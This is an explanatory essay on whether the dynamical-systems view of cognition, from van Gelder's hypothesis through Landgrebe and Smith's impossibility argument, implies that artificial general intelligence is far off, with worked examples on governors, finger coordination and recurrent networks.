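# Does the dynamical-systems view of cognition imply that artificial general intelligence will take a long time to build?

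## The argument and the terms it uses

The dynamical-systems view of cognition is that perceiving, thinking and acting should be described with the mathematics of change over time, which physicists apply to pendulums and planets. Its best-known statement is the philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1998 dynamical hypothesis, the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems and are best understood as such.

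Some people infer from the dynamical-systems view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, is a long way off. They argue that a mind is a large system of interacting mechanisms, and that nobody can list and rebuild them all within a few decades. Others reply that ingenuity, automated search and engineering effort will produce a working system sooner, perhaps without anyone listing the mechanisms.

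In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the biggest source of uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is how much "special sauce" an advanced AI needs. By this he means the design that evolution put into human brains, beyond their size and the time they spend learning. If engineers need only a little of it, the growth of AI models in size and training is a fair guide to the date. If they need about as much as the brain contains, AGI could be far away even when models are enormous.

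### States, rules, attractors and coupling

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule that fixes how the state changes over time. A pendulum with a little friction at its pivot is a simple case. Two numbers make up its state: the angle θ between the rod and the vertical, and the speed ω at which that angle is changing. The angle alone would not do, since a photograph of a pendulum does not show whether the weight is rising or falling. The rule is a pair of equations:

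dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ − cω

Here g is the strength of gravity, L the length of the rod and c the amount of friction. The first equation restates the definition of ω. The second gives the effects of gravity, which pulls the weight back towards the bottom, and friction, which slows it down. Anyone who knows the current state can use the rule to work out the state a moment later, and can repeat this step to work out the whole motion.

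This pendulum ends up at rest, hanging straight down, almost wherever it starts. That final state is an attractor, a state or pattern of states that a system settles into from nearby starting points. An attractor can also be a movement. In a pendulum clock, a falling weight replaces the energy lost to friction, so the pendulum settles into a steady swing and returns to it after a light knock.

If two pendulums are joined by a spring, the second equation for the first pendulum gains a term, k(θ₂ − θ₁), where k depends on the spring's stiffness. Predicting the first pendulum now requires knowing the state of the second. This dependence is called coupling, and it matters to a designer because changing one part alters what the other does. Shortening one rod, for example, changes how both pendulums move. Two coupled pendulums are still easy to analyse. A complex system has many coupled parts,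 and its overall behaviour is hard or impossible to derive from the rules of those parts. Most people who argue from dynamics that progress will be slow have something like this in mind.

The bare definition is broad enough to include a laptop, with the contents of memory as the state and the operation of the circuits as the rule. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who trained in nonlinear dynamics, accepts in *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* (2026) that all computational systems are dynamical systems, and he calls the supposed opposition between dynamics and computation "deeply misguided". Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who supported computational accounts of the mind, used similar terms in *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, where he wrote that talk about a mind refers to the processes that move a brain from state to state. So calling brains dynamical does not distinguish them from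 software. If brains are especially hard to reproduce, it must be because of the kind of dynamical system they are, above all how many parts they have and how those parts depend on each other.

### The bag of tricks

One influential picture of those parts comes from the study of vision. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran is the best-known advocate of the idea that perception is a "bag of tricks", a collection of rules of thumb that evolution accumulated because each worked well enough, with no general method behind them. Two of his articles for Scientific American give examples. Many combinations of shape and lighting could produce the same shading on a surface, so the brain simplifies the problem by assuming a single light source. When a spot of light disappears in one place and another appears elsewhere, people see movement. If the movement is ambiguous, the visual system uses tricks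 that reflect built-in knowledge to settle on one interpretation.

People use many of these tricks to judge depth. Researchers often regard binocular disparity, the slight difference between the two eyes' images, as the most reliable cue. According to *Cue combination for depth perception in macular degeneration*, people also use the convergence of parallel lines, the changing grain of textures, blur, relative size, shading, and motion parallax (nearby things sweep across the view faster than distant ones when the head moves). These other cues matter to patients with macular degeneration, who lose stereoscopic depth wherever the disease has destroyed vision in either eye. *Augmenting Performance*, a review of headsets for surgeons, adds occlusion, in which a near object blocks a far one, and two cues from the eyes themselves: how far they turn inwards and how they change shape to focus on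 an object. The review follows a well-known list of nine cues by the psychologists James Cutting and Peter Vishton.

Depth cues supply different kinds of information. Disparity can show how much depth lies between two points, whereas a cup hiding part of a plate shows only that the cup is nearer. According to *Conflicting ordinal and metric depth information interferes with depth matching*, researchers know less about how the visual system combines these two kinds of cue than about how it combines cues that all show the amount of depth. A complete list of depth mechanisms would therefore need to include the mechanisms that combine cues.

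The count of nine depends on where one draws the lines between mechanisms. *Cues, clues and the cognitivisation of perception* argues that disparity, motion parallax, linear perspective, texture gradients and occlusion are all consequences of projective geometry, the mathematics of how a scene projects onto a viewpoint. Disparity compares the views from two eyes, and motion parallax compares the views from one moving eye. Counted this way, several mechanisms are applications of one principle. The unification is partial, since shading and blur also depend on light and optics, but it makes it risky to argue from the number of mechanisms alone.

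The image of a bag is also misleading in one respect, because it suggests that the contents work independently. Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski, in *A Critique of Pure Vision* (1994), collected evidence that visual mechanisms depend heavily on one another. They were arguing against a view, which they admitted to caricaturing, in which vision proceeds in strict stages and the brain works out edges, motion, stereo depth and shape from shading before it recognises objects. In one experiment people walked slowly backwards while looking into two hollow masks, one upright and one upside down. From half a metre they correctly saw both masks as hollow. At about one metre the upright mask usually seemed to bulge outwards like an ordinary face, but the inverted one still looked hollow until they were one and a half to two metres away. Only the orientation differed, so it seems that recognising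 a face changed the shape people saw.

Another experiment used a single dot blinking on and off beside a square. Viewers saw no movement. When the experimenters played a tone in the left ear as the dot came on and in the right ear as it went off, viewers saw the dot travel behind the square. A third experiment used a stereo pair whose two images differed only in the edges of an illusory square, which the brain fills in. People still saw a striped square floating in front of its background, which means that a supposedly late process had made a supposedly early one possible.

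The sound experiment and the comparison of the two masks were unpublished observations when the chapter appeared, and Churchland and colleagues conceded that none of their criticisms was convincing on its own. They relied on the criticisms taken together, along with anatomical findings in monkeys, where the nerve fibres running back towards earlier visual areas typically equal or outnumber those running forward. If they are right, a researcher who wants to copy how the brain sees depth must also find out what face recognition and hearing contribute to it.

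Minsky extended the same idea from vision to all thought. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section near the end of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." Intelligence, on his account, comes from a great diversity of imperfect methods. Some are evolutionary leftovers from fish, amphibians and reptiles, some are habits that a child acquires, and many come ready-made from language and culture. They are valuable largely because they fail in different circumstances, so a person who gets stuck can nearly always try something else. According to the Academy of Achievement's profile of Minsky, he and his collaborator Seymour Papert explained this variety by arguing that different tasks require fundamentally different mechanisms. Minsky also applied the idea to life in general, saying in an interview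 for Web of Stories that animals have no survival instinct, "just a collection of mechanisms" that solve problems in different situations.

Push Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) opens with a quotation that puts the number of specialised subsystems in the brain in the thousands and suggests that particle physics, with its search for one unifying principle, is a poor model for the study of minds. The same passage treats constructing a mind as a problem of organisation, and Minsky wrote his book partly as a construction plan. He told readers in the prologue, which Durusau reproduces in *The Society of the Mind* (2013), that one can build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself. Minsky, the leading theorist of the many-mechanism mind, thus did not take the number of mechanisms as a reason to think a mind could not be built.

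### From the brain to a forecast

To get from these views of the brain to a date for AGI takes four premises:

1. Cognition is a dynamical system.
2. That system consists of many coupled mechanisms, each contributing some specific ability.
3. Building AGI requires engineers to identify those mechanisms and rebuild them.
4. Identifying and rebuilding them is slow at any feasible level of effort.

If all four premises are true, AGI will not arrive soon. This version of the argument combines several sources. The first premise comes from van Gelder, and the second builds on material from Ramachandran and Minsky. The other two draw on a wider scepticism about treating brains as machines that someone could program. The neuroscientist Romain Brette is a current example. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, he rejects the comparison of evolution to programming and doubts that neural networks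 are universal models. However, he is writing about the theory of the brain and does not predict when AGI will arrive.

Kokotajlo comes closest to stating the whole inference, though he thinks it is a bad one. He describes a pattern of argument he had met many times: the brain has some property that seems important to how it works, nobody knows how to give that property to an AI, evolution took a long time to produce it, and therefore advanced AI is not near. A friend who read his draft gave several examples. Brains probably do not learn by backpropagation, the method that adjusts the connections in artificial networks. A map of neurons and connection strengths may leave out chemical processes that matter. Brains can put surviving tissue to new uses after an injury.

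The first two premises describe brains, while the third and fourth describe engineering, so one can consistently accept the description of brains and reject the forecast. *A Critique of Pure Vision* contains an example. To see a moving object, a visual system must match features in one view with features in the next. In 1979 the computer scientist Shimon Ullman published an algorithm that does this using only local information, by trying possible matches and settling on the set with the smallest total distance. Churchland and colleagues argued that human vision works differently and draws on the whole scene, but they granted that a computer running Ullman's algorithm performs the task. An engineer had therefore reproduced the ability without the brain's mechanism for it. One narrow task proves little about general intelligence, but it shows that the claim that engineers must rebuild the brain's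 mechanisms needs a separate argument.

The counter-claim starts with an objection to that requirement. Engineers need a system with the right abilities, and mechanisms unlike the brain's may produce them. Even if the brain's mechanisms are the best or only ones, a network might acquire them through training (the automatic adjustment of its parameters to improve its outputs) without anyone having identified them. Engineers could then skip enumeration, which means writing down the mechanisms one by one before building them.

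In his counter-claim, Kokotajlo also denies that the remaining work must be slow. He lists three resources for it: automated search that is far more efficient than evolution, larger networks with longer training, and human ingenuity helped by hints from biology. He expects more computing power to make it easier to find a design that works, but he doesn't expect a failing design to start working just because someone enlarges it. He offers the history of powered flight as a precedent.

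By Kokotajlo's standard, a defender of the argument must identify a property of the brain, show that advanced AI probably needs it, and show that engineers will not obtain it fairly quickly once their networks are large enough and train for long enough. Describing how complicated the brain is is therefore not enough. He accepts that such a case can be made for some properties. The unresolved disagreement, as another writer he quotes puts it, is whether training from random starting values can produce advanced AI, or whether designers will have to build in many assumptions from neuroscience by hand.

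### Impossible, slow and uncertain

Testing the argument requires putting a number on "a short time". A reasonable range is a few years to about two decades, which from the end of 2026 extends to the mid-2040s. The argument's conclusion would then be false if AGI were built in 2040, but not if it were built in 2070.

Some critics of AI make the much stronger claim that AGI is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for instance, argue that no mathematical model can capture a complex system such as the mind. A forecaster who accepted this would give AGI a probability of zero at every date, while one who accepted only that AGI is slow to build would still expect it, but most likely after the 2040s. The two claims need different evidence. For example, the existence of human brains is some reason to doubt that AGI is impossible, because it shows that matter can be arranged to think, but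 it doesn't indicate how long engineers will need to build it.

People easily mistake uncertainty about how long AGI will take for evidence that it will take a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 mechanisms are still missing and engineers can supply ten a year, so the work takes twenty years. If nobody has actually counted the mechanisms, and the true number could as well be 50 or 800, the work might take five years or eighty. Ignorance about the brain therefore makes both an early and a late arrival more plausible. To conclude that AGI is far off, one needs a further reason to think that the number is large or that each mechanism takes a long time to supply.

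## What the dynamical view of cognition claims and what follows from it

The premise that cognition is a dynamical system goes back to two papers by van Gelder. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), he argued that researchers had a serious alternative to treating thought as computation. In 1998 he developed that alternative into the dynamical hypothesis and answered twelve objections to it. Neither paper predicts when anyone will build an AI. Whether a forecaster can use them depends on what van Gelder meant by a dynamical system. He meant something narrower than a set of states with a rule for how they change.

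### Two ways to govern a steam engine

Van Gelder's main example is the control of a steam engine's speed. An engine that drives a mill's machinery has to turn its flywheel at a constant speed, although the load and the boiler pressure keep changing. The best way to control the speed is to adjust the throttle valve, which lets steam into the pistons.

*Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler, 1993) reports an early version of van Gelder's argument, which begins with how a programmer might automate the valve. The programmer's "computational governor" measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure needed, calculates how far to turn the valve, turns it, and starts again. Van Gelder counted six components in such a device, including an executive that keeps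 the steps in order.

James Watt's centrifugal governor does the same job with a vertical spindle, geared to the flywheel, and two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. The angle θ between an arm and the spindle obeys this equation:

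d²θ/dt² = (nΩ)² sin θ cos θ − (g/L) sin θ − c dθ/dt

The left-hand side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the last two terms are the pendulum's gravity and friction terms, with L now the length of an arm. The new term is the outward push from spinning. Ω is the engine's speed and n is the gear ratio, so nΩ is the spindle's speed. The push grows with the square of that speed and with the ball's distance from the spindle, which is proportional to sin θ. Only the part of the push along the ball's arc moves the arm, which gives the cos θ.

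If the engine runs steadily, the arms settle at the angle where spin and gravity balance, given by cos θ = g/(L(nΩ)²). With arms 30 centimetres long and a spindle turning once a second, that angle is about 34 degrees. If the spindle turns one fifth faster, the angle is about 55 degrees, so a modest change in speed moves the valve a long way.

The equation treats Ω as given, but the engine's speed depends on the valve, and the valve depends on θ. A full description needs another equation for the engine that includes θ, and the two have to be solved together. The governor and the engine are coupled in the same sense as two pendulums joined by a spring. Van Gelder thought this coupling made the usual vocabulary of computation unhelpful. Measuring and calculating are not separate stages in the governor. He also objected to saying that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, because the two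 match only when the engine is running steadily, and the governor matters most when it is not. The angle is both a cause and an effect of the speed.

The dynamical machine in this comparison has fewer parts, which is surprising for someone estimating how hard a mind is to build. Van Gelder also concluded from the comparison that fundamentally different kinds of system can perform the same task, the first of three morals that Eliasmith (1997) lists in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*. Van Gelder wanted to show that a mind need not be a computer just because a computer could do what it does. The same point counts equally against the premise that engineers must rebuild the brain's own mechanisms.

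### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis has two parts. The nature hypothesis is that, in people and animals, the system responsible for each kind of cognitive performance is dynamical. The knowledge hypothesis is that researchers can and should understand cognition with dynamical models and the mathematics that goes with them. This second hypothesis is bolder, because someone could accept that brains are dynamical and still doubt that anyone will ever write down useful equations for them. It is also more encouraging for an engineer, because it implies that cognition can be understood.

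To keep the nature hypothesis from being trivially true, van Gelder required a dynamical system to be quantitative, meaning that distances between its states systematically affect its behaviour. For example, an arm at 34 degrees is closer to 35 than to 55, and these distances affect how it moves. The symbols on the tape of a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory, differ from one another but have no such distances between them. The machine's next step depends on which symbol is present, and any other set of distinct symbols would work as well. In systems that are quantitative in a stronger sense, the amount of change also depends on how much time has passed, as in the governor.

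The system must also be the one at the highest level relevant to the performance. A laptop's circuits are dynamical, but van Gelder still regarded the laptop's tax calculation as digital, so the fact that neurons are dynamical is not enough to meet this condition.

People who cite the hypothesis to argue that AGI is far off tend to overlook the limits van Gelder placed on it. He confined it to natural agents and took no stand on whether digital computers could think. He accepted that most, if not all, of the dynamical systems relevant to cognitive science are computable, so a digital computer can in principle calculate their behaviour to any desired accuracy. He also presented the hypothesis as an open empirical question that only long research would settle.

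### Two fingers and one equation

The best-known success of the dynamical approach is a mathematical model of rhythmic finger movements. People can wag their index fingers from side to side in an anti-phase pattern, in which one flexes while the other extends. If they gradually speed up, their fingers at some point switch involuntarily to the in-phase pattern, in which both flex at the same time. Slowing down again does not bring back the first pattern. Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985) presented the model in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements* and compared the switch to the change of gait in a moving animal.

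Their model has a single variable, the relative phase φ, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, expressed as an angle. In-phase movement is φ = 0 and anti-phase movement is φ = π, or half a cycle. The rule is:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Both a and b are positive, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. At φ = 0 and φ = π both sines are zero, so fingers moving exactly in either pattern would stay in it forever. Real fingers wobble, so a pattern lasts only if the wobbles die away.

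Suppose the fingers are slightly off anti-phase, so that φ = π + ε for some small ε. Then sin φ is approximately −ε, and sin 2φ is approximately 2ε. Putting these into the rule gives:

dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ε

If b/a is greater than 1/4, the bracket is negative and the wobble shrinks, so anti-phase movement is an attractor. If b/a is less than 1/4, the bracket is positive and the wobble grows until the fingers have left the pattern. The same calculation near φ = 0 gives dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε, so a wobble around in-phase movement shrinks at every speed. This explains why people who begin in phase never switch. It also explains why people who have switched do not return when they slow down. The anti-phase attractor reappears, but the fingers are already moving in phase, and that pattern is still stable.

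The calculation also yields a prediction that nobody built into the model. The time a wobble takes to die away is proportional to 1/(4b − a). With a set to 1, that is half a unit of time when b is 0.75, five units when b is 0.3 and 25 when b is 0.26. As people approach the switch, they should therefore recover more and more slowly from a nudge, and their movements should become more variable. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, contrast this with the idea that the brain stores a program for each pattern and changes programs at a set speed, as an automatic gearbox changes gear. That idea gives no reason to expect slower recovery or more variable movement before the switch. Kelso helped to devise the model, so he is hardly a neutral judge of it, but an experiment could refute its predictions. Researchers have since extended the model to an arm and a leg, to the wrist and elbow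 of one arm, and to two people watching each other move.

Fuchs and Kelso point out that hundreds of muscles and joints take part in ordinary movement. Yet one variable and, once time is measured in suitable units, one parameter are enough to describe how the fingers keep together and when they stop doing so. Eliasmith (1996), in *The third contender*, counts a preference for models with few variables among the dynamicists' defining commitments, and quotes van Gelder and his co-author Robert Port on their aim of finding a small, tractable model with the same qualitative behaviour as the brain. So calling cognition dynamical does not entail that it consists of many mechanisms, and if anything, the people who first described it that way hoped to find that large parts of it did not.

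That hope may be too optimistic. The finger equation describes a pattern of movement and would not help anybody build a hand. Van Gelder thought that a person is as many dynamical systems as it takes to produce every kind of cognitive performance. Describing them could take a great many short equations, and the dynamical view doesn't specify how many.

### Dynamics against computation

The forecast often relies on a further idea, that computers are the wrong kind of system to reproduce a dynamical mind. Van Gelder encouraged this idea in 1995 by describing cognition as the behaviour of a noncomputational dynamical system. His critics accepted that cognition is dynamical but disputed that it is noncomputational.

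Eliasmith objected that van Gelder had mistaken one theory of computation, in which minds manipulate symbols, for computation in general. Researchers who model the mind with neural networks describe those networks as computing and analyse them with dynamical mathematics, and see no conflict. The governor also could not serve dynamicists as the Turing machine serves their opponents. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, and theorists have proved exactly which other systems are equivalent to it, whereas the governor is a physical device, and nobody has said what makes a mind "relevantly similar" to it. Even van Gelder's favourite psychological example, a model of motivation and choice by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, was called computational by its inventors.

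In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac likewise thinks that the rejection of computation relies too heavily on intuitions about simple devices such as the governor. He suggests analog computers as a better comparison, in particular the MONIAC, which used flowing water to calculate the behaviour of an economy.

In a 1998 reply to van Gelder, the physicist James Crutchfield proposed measuring the computation inside a dynamical system by asking how much information about the past its present state stores, how that information moves between its parts, and how it shapes what happens next. Shalizi's *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* describes one way to connect the dynamical and computational descriptions. A researcher divides the system's continuous range of states into a few regions, gives each region a symbol, and records the sequence of symbols as the system moves. For some systems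 and some divisions, the sequence follows the kind of rules that computer scientists study.

The two fingers are a small example. We can use 1 for values of φ near anti-phase and 0 for values near in-phase. While the fingers move slowly, a 1 stays 1 and a 0 stays 0. Speeding up turns a 1 into a 0 and leaves a 0 unchanged. The fingers therefore act as one bit of memory with a reset switch, while also following the Haken-Kelso-Bunz equation. Shalizi adds that it would be very hard to find out whether the symbols psychologists have proposed emerge from the brain in this way, and that much of mental life may have no useful symbolic description.

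By 1998 van Gelder had conceded much of this. He agreed that dynamical systems can compute and disputed only the claim that minds are digital computers. Whether they are is a real scientific question, but it has little to do with whether a digital computer could have the abilities of a mind, since he also thought the relevant systems were computable.

Other criticisms concern what the dynamical view explains. Eliasmith complained that some psychologists had borrowed the vocabulary of dynamical systems theory without the equations. Chaos has a precise meaning in mathematics, but different authors had equated it with creativity, destructiveness or overwhelming anxiety. Crutchfield pointed out that the mathematics fits brains poorly because it was developed around systems with few variables, no noise and plenty of time to settle, whereas brains have many variables, are noisy and must react before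 they settle.

*On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* (Beer, 2023) argues that the bare mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. Randall Beer is sympathetic to the dynamical approach, and van Gelder had cited his work as showing that dynamical agents could behave intelligently without internal representations. Beer also denies that a single "dynamical hypothesis" covers the varied work done under that name, and he sketches a more specific framework that draws on the study of bodies, environments and nervous systems. If the bare idea is too weak to be a theory of cognition, it is also too weak to predict when AGI will arrive, so any forecast has to rest on the more specific claims.

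### Bodies, surroundings and speed

The claim about coupling with the world is the most substantial of these. In a passage quoted in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, van Gelder and Port wrote that the cognitive system is the whole made up of nervous system, body and environment, and that it "continuously coevolves" with the world rather than sending it messages or commands. When a tennis player returns a serve, her movement changes what she sees, which changes how she moves, so there is no moment at which the input is complete. The shot also depends on how long each of her thoughts takes, which a theory that only lists them in order leaves out.

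This is a fair criticism of much of the older cognitive science, and it gives some reason to expect that a system trained without a body will be bad at controlling one. But neural-network researchers can answer it. Eliasmith notes that they had already built convincing models of sensorimotor coordination and of rhythmic movements such as swimming. Nor does coupling to a changing world require a machine like Watt's, since a digital controller that repeats its cycle often enough will also hold a flywheel steady. Wheeler, who sympathised with the dynamicists, granted that the governing problem could have a computational solution and insisted only that the centrifugal governor was not one.

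Dynamicists also argue that speeding up the parts of a dynamical system tenfold would produce a different system, perhaps one that does not work at all. A computation, by contrast, gives the same answer on a faster processor. If it takes three steps of ten milliseconds each, a processor ten times as fast will finish it in three milliseconds instead of thirty.

The finger model shows when this is true. Moving the fingers faster lowers b/a, and below 1/4 one of the two patterns ceases to exist, so in this case more speed produces a different system. But multiplying both a and b by ten leaves their ratio unchanged, and φ then follows the same path in a tenth of the time. In general, speeding up everything by the same factor gives the same behaviour sooner, while speeding up only some parts changes the behaviour. A brain with neurons ten times as fast would therefore behave differently if it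 were attached to ordinary limbs in a world with ordinary gravity. If a simulated brain had simulated surroundings, both could be sped up together, which would leave its behaviour the same.

The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that replacing components piecemeal will produce a faster thinker. It is a much weaker reason to expect AGI to arrive late, because it concerns changing the speed of a mind that already works.

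### Copying a dynamical system with a network

Suppose that cognition is dynamical in van Gelder's full sense. Could an artificial network do the same thing? Ken-ichi Funahashi and Yuichi Nakamura proved a relevant theorem in *Approximation of Dynamical Systems by Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1993). A recurrent network is one whose units feed back into one another, so that its present activity influences its future activity. In the kind they studied, the activity uᵢ of each unit changes according to:

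duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ/τ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(uⱼ) + Iᵢ

The first term makes the activity fade at a pace set by the time constant τ. The sum is the combined influence of all the units, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps each unit's output within limits. Iᵢ is input from outside. The network is thus itself a dynamical system, and the connection strengths set the coupling between its parts.

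Funahashi and Nakamura showed that such a network can approximate any dynamical system with a smooth rule, over any finite stretch of time and to any desired accuracy, provided it has enough additional hidden units and starts in the right state. The proof builds on an earlier result that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The rule of a dynamical system is such a function, since it assigns a rate of change to each state, so a network can approximate it. The rest of the proof shows that a small error in the rule causes only a small error in the path, and that a recurrent network can contain the approximation.

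The restriction to finite time comes from the way errors build up. If the approximate rule is wrong by at most δ, and L measures how fast the true rule can drive neighbouring states apart, then after a time t the path is wrong by at most

(δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

If L = 1 and δ = 0.001, the error is at most about 0.15 after five units of time, but after ten the bound is 22, which may be too large to be useful. To guarantee an error of at most 0.15 at time ten, the rule would have to be about 150 times as accurate. These are worst cases, and errors will often shrink in a system with strong attractors. Still, a network could reproduce the motion of a clock's pendulum for an hour and have it run down the next day without violating the theorem.

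A larger gap for this question is that the theorem proves a suitable network exists but doesn't specify how many units it needs for a system like the brain, or how to find the connection strengths. Engineers find them by training the network, and they need experiments to learn whether training succeeds. The theorem does rule out the inference from "the brain is a dynamical system" to "a neural network cannot do what the brain does". A sceptic such as Landgrebe or Smith, who holds that mathematical models cannot capture a mind at all, has to deny that the brain meets the theorem's conditions.

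### A language model as a dynamical system

Language models, which now lead AI research, already fit the description of a dynamical system. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its state is the text so far. Its rule is to feed that text through the network, compute a probability for every possible next token, pick one, and add it to the end. The longer text becomes the new state, and the process repeats. Usually the pick involves chance, so the rule is random. If the program always picks the most likely token, the rule is deterministic, and because a model with a limited memory for text has only finitely many states, it must eventually repeat itself. Small models often get stuck repeating a phrase early on, and this loop is a kind of attractor.

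Language models even meet the weaker version of van Gelder's stricter definition. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the distances between these lists affect what the model does next. But a model's time steps are tokens, and the text is the same whether the next token takes a millisecond or a minute. A dynamicist can fairly say that a language model is dynamical in a more limited sense than a tennis player, who has to act in real time.

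Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, measured this process with tools made for brain recordings. They used GPT-2-medium, a small and now very old model with 345 million parameters, and recorded 128 of its internal values at each of 256 successive tokens. Their score combines how long fluctuations in those values persist with how much the values drift in and out of step. They ran the model 15 times in each of five conditions. In the first, the prompts asked for proofs, plans and step-by-step explanations. In the second, the prompts asked for endless repetition. In the other three, the experimenters made the choice of tokens very random, removed most of the attention heads (the components that relate each token to earlier ones) from four late layers, or added noise to the connection strengths in those layers. The score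 was higher in the first condition than in the other four.

Ugail and Howard set the score's ideal level of persistence by the values typical of awake human brains, a choice they describe as a rule of thumb. The score does not measure whether the model's proofs were any good, and the runs repeatedly used the same ten prompts. However, the damage was in layers 20 to 23, while the recordings came from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, which run earlier. Damage to a late layer can affect an early one only by changing the output token, which is then fed back into the model. Any effect in the recordings must therefore have come through the feedback loop that makes text generation a dynamical process.

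### What the premises gain

The dynamical view supports the first premise and little else. That premise is as true of GPT-2 as of a brain if "dynamical system" is meant in the broad sense. In van Gelder's stricter sense, it is a reasonable hypothesis about brains, supported by good evidence from the coordination of movement and much less from reasoning or language.

The dynamical view supports only half of the second premise. Dynamicists have good reasons to say that brain, body and surroundings are tightly coupled, but they don't say how many mechanisms are involved, and their most successful model replaces hundreds of moving parts with one variable. An argument that there are many mechanisms has to come from neuroscience.

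Van Gelder's own example of the two governors counts against the premise that engineers must identify and rebuild the brain's mechanisms. Nothing in the dynamical view indicates how long the work would take.

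## Arguments from theory that complex minds cannot be modelled, listed or learned

Van Gelder expected researchers to understand minds with equations. Other writers begin from a similar picture of the brain but conclude that some step towards AGI is impossible. Depending on the writer, that step is modelling the brain, designing its parts, listing what objects can be used for, or learning human behaviour from examples.

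### Modelling a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the boldest of these claims. Landgrebe founded a German AI company and Smith is a philosopher, and both are enthusiastic about AI for narrow tasks. But they hold that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, let alone a person. Slightly condensed, their argument has five premises:

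1. AGI would have to be at least comparable to people in intelligence.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics alone rules out a solution. They mainly mean that AGI is mathematically impossible. The second edition of their book keeps the core argument (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025).

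Their notion of a complex system is more specific than "many coupled parts". Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, sets out the seven properties they use:

- The system's parts and boundaries change over time, and new kinds of part can appear.
- Different kinds of part interact in different ways, whereas mass and velocity are enough to describe how planets interact.
- All four of the basic physical forces are typically at work in it.
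- Averaging over its possible states does not predict its path through them. Physicists call such a system non-ergodic.
- A reliable supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- The line between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later.

They regard any one of these properties as enough to make a system complex. By that standard, even a very simple system can be complex. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hung from the weight of another, moves chaotically after a hard push, yet its equations fit on a few lines and a laptop can solve them step by step. If an error in the starting angle grows tenfold every second, a measurement accurate to a millionth of a degree gives a prediction that is wrong by a whole degree after six seconds. Measuring a thousand times more finely delays that error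 by only three seconds. The simulation soon stops matching the real pendulum's path, but it still produces the same kinds of swing and somersault.

Simon's main objection relies on the difference between copying one particular thing and making another thing of the same type. Forecasters may never be able to predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who hopes to live on as software might need an exact copy of one brain, but an AGI developer needs only a new system with human-level intelligence, which is not the same as a system as complex as a human. So even if the fourth and fifth premises are true, they imply only that nobody can copy a specific person.

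An AGI might still need prediction to deal with its environment. It would have to cope with weather, markets and other people, all of which are complex systems, and Landgrebe and Smith argued in an earlier paper that machines could not. Simon answers that people don't predict these systems exactly either. The best tools anyone has for dealing with hurricanes are computer models, which are flawed. If flawed models are good enough for coping, a machine can cope by using them. If they are not, people cannot cope either, and a machine would not have to cope in order to match them.

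William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, where Smith also works, attacks the second premise more directly in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which also requires going through the same internal steps. He argues that an AGI only has to fall within the range of human intelligence, so an imperfect simulation would be enough. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers lack.

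The whole argument depends on the second premise, which is a stronger version of the claim that engineers must identify and rebuild the brain's mechanisms. Landgrebe and Smith say they consider and reject other routes to AGI. But if one of those routes could work, the difficulty of modelling the brain does not affect whether AGI is possible.

Rapaport also denies that they have shown the fourth premise to be true in the mathematical sense. Their own example of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, which is to write a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no such program exists. Suppose there were one, called H. Then someone could write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if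 H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's prediction about D is therefore wrong, so no such H can exist, whatever mathematics people invent later.

Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. They review the known methods of modelling, argue that each fails on complex systems, and cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no advance would change this. Rapaport finds them hedging in places, as when they write that nobody can model the nervous system with any "existing form of mathematics". He separates the claim that no currently known method can model complex systems from the claim that no possible method can. Landgrebe and Smith tend to conflate the two, but their evidence supports only the first claim and their argument needs the second.

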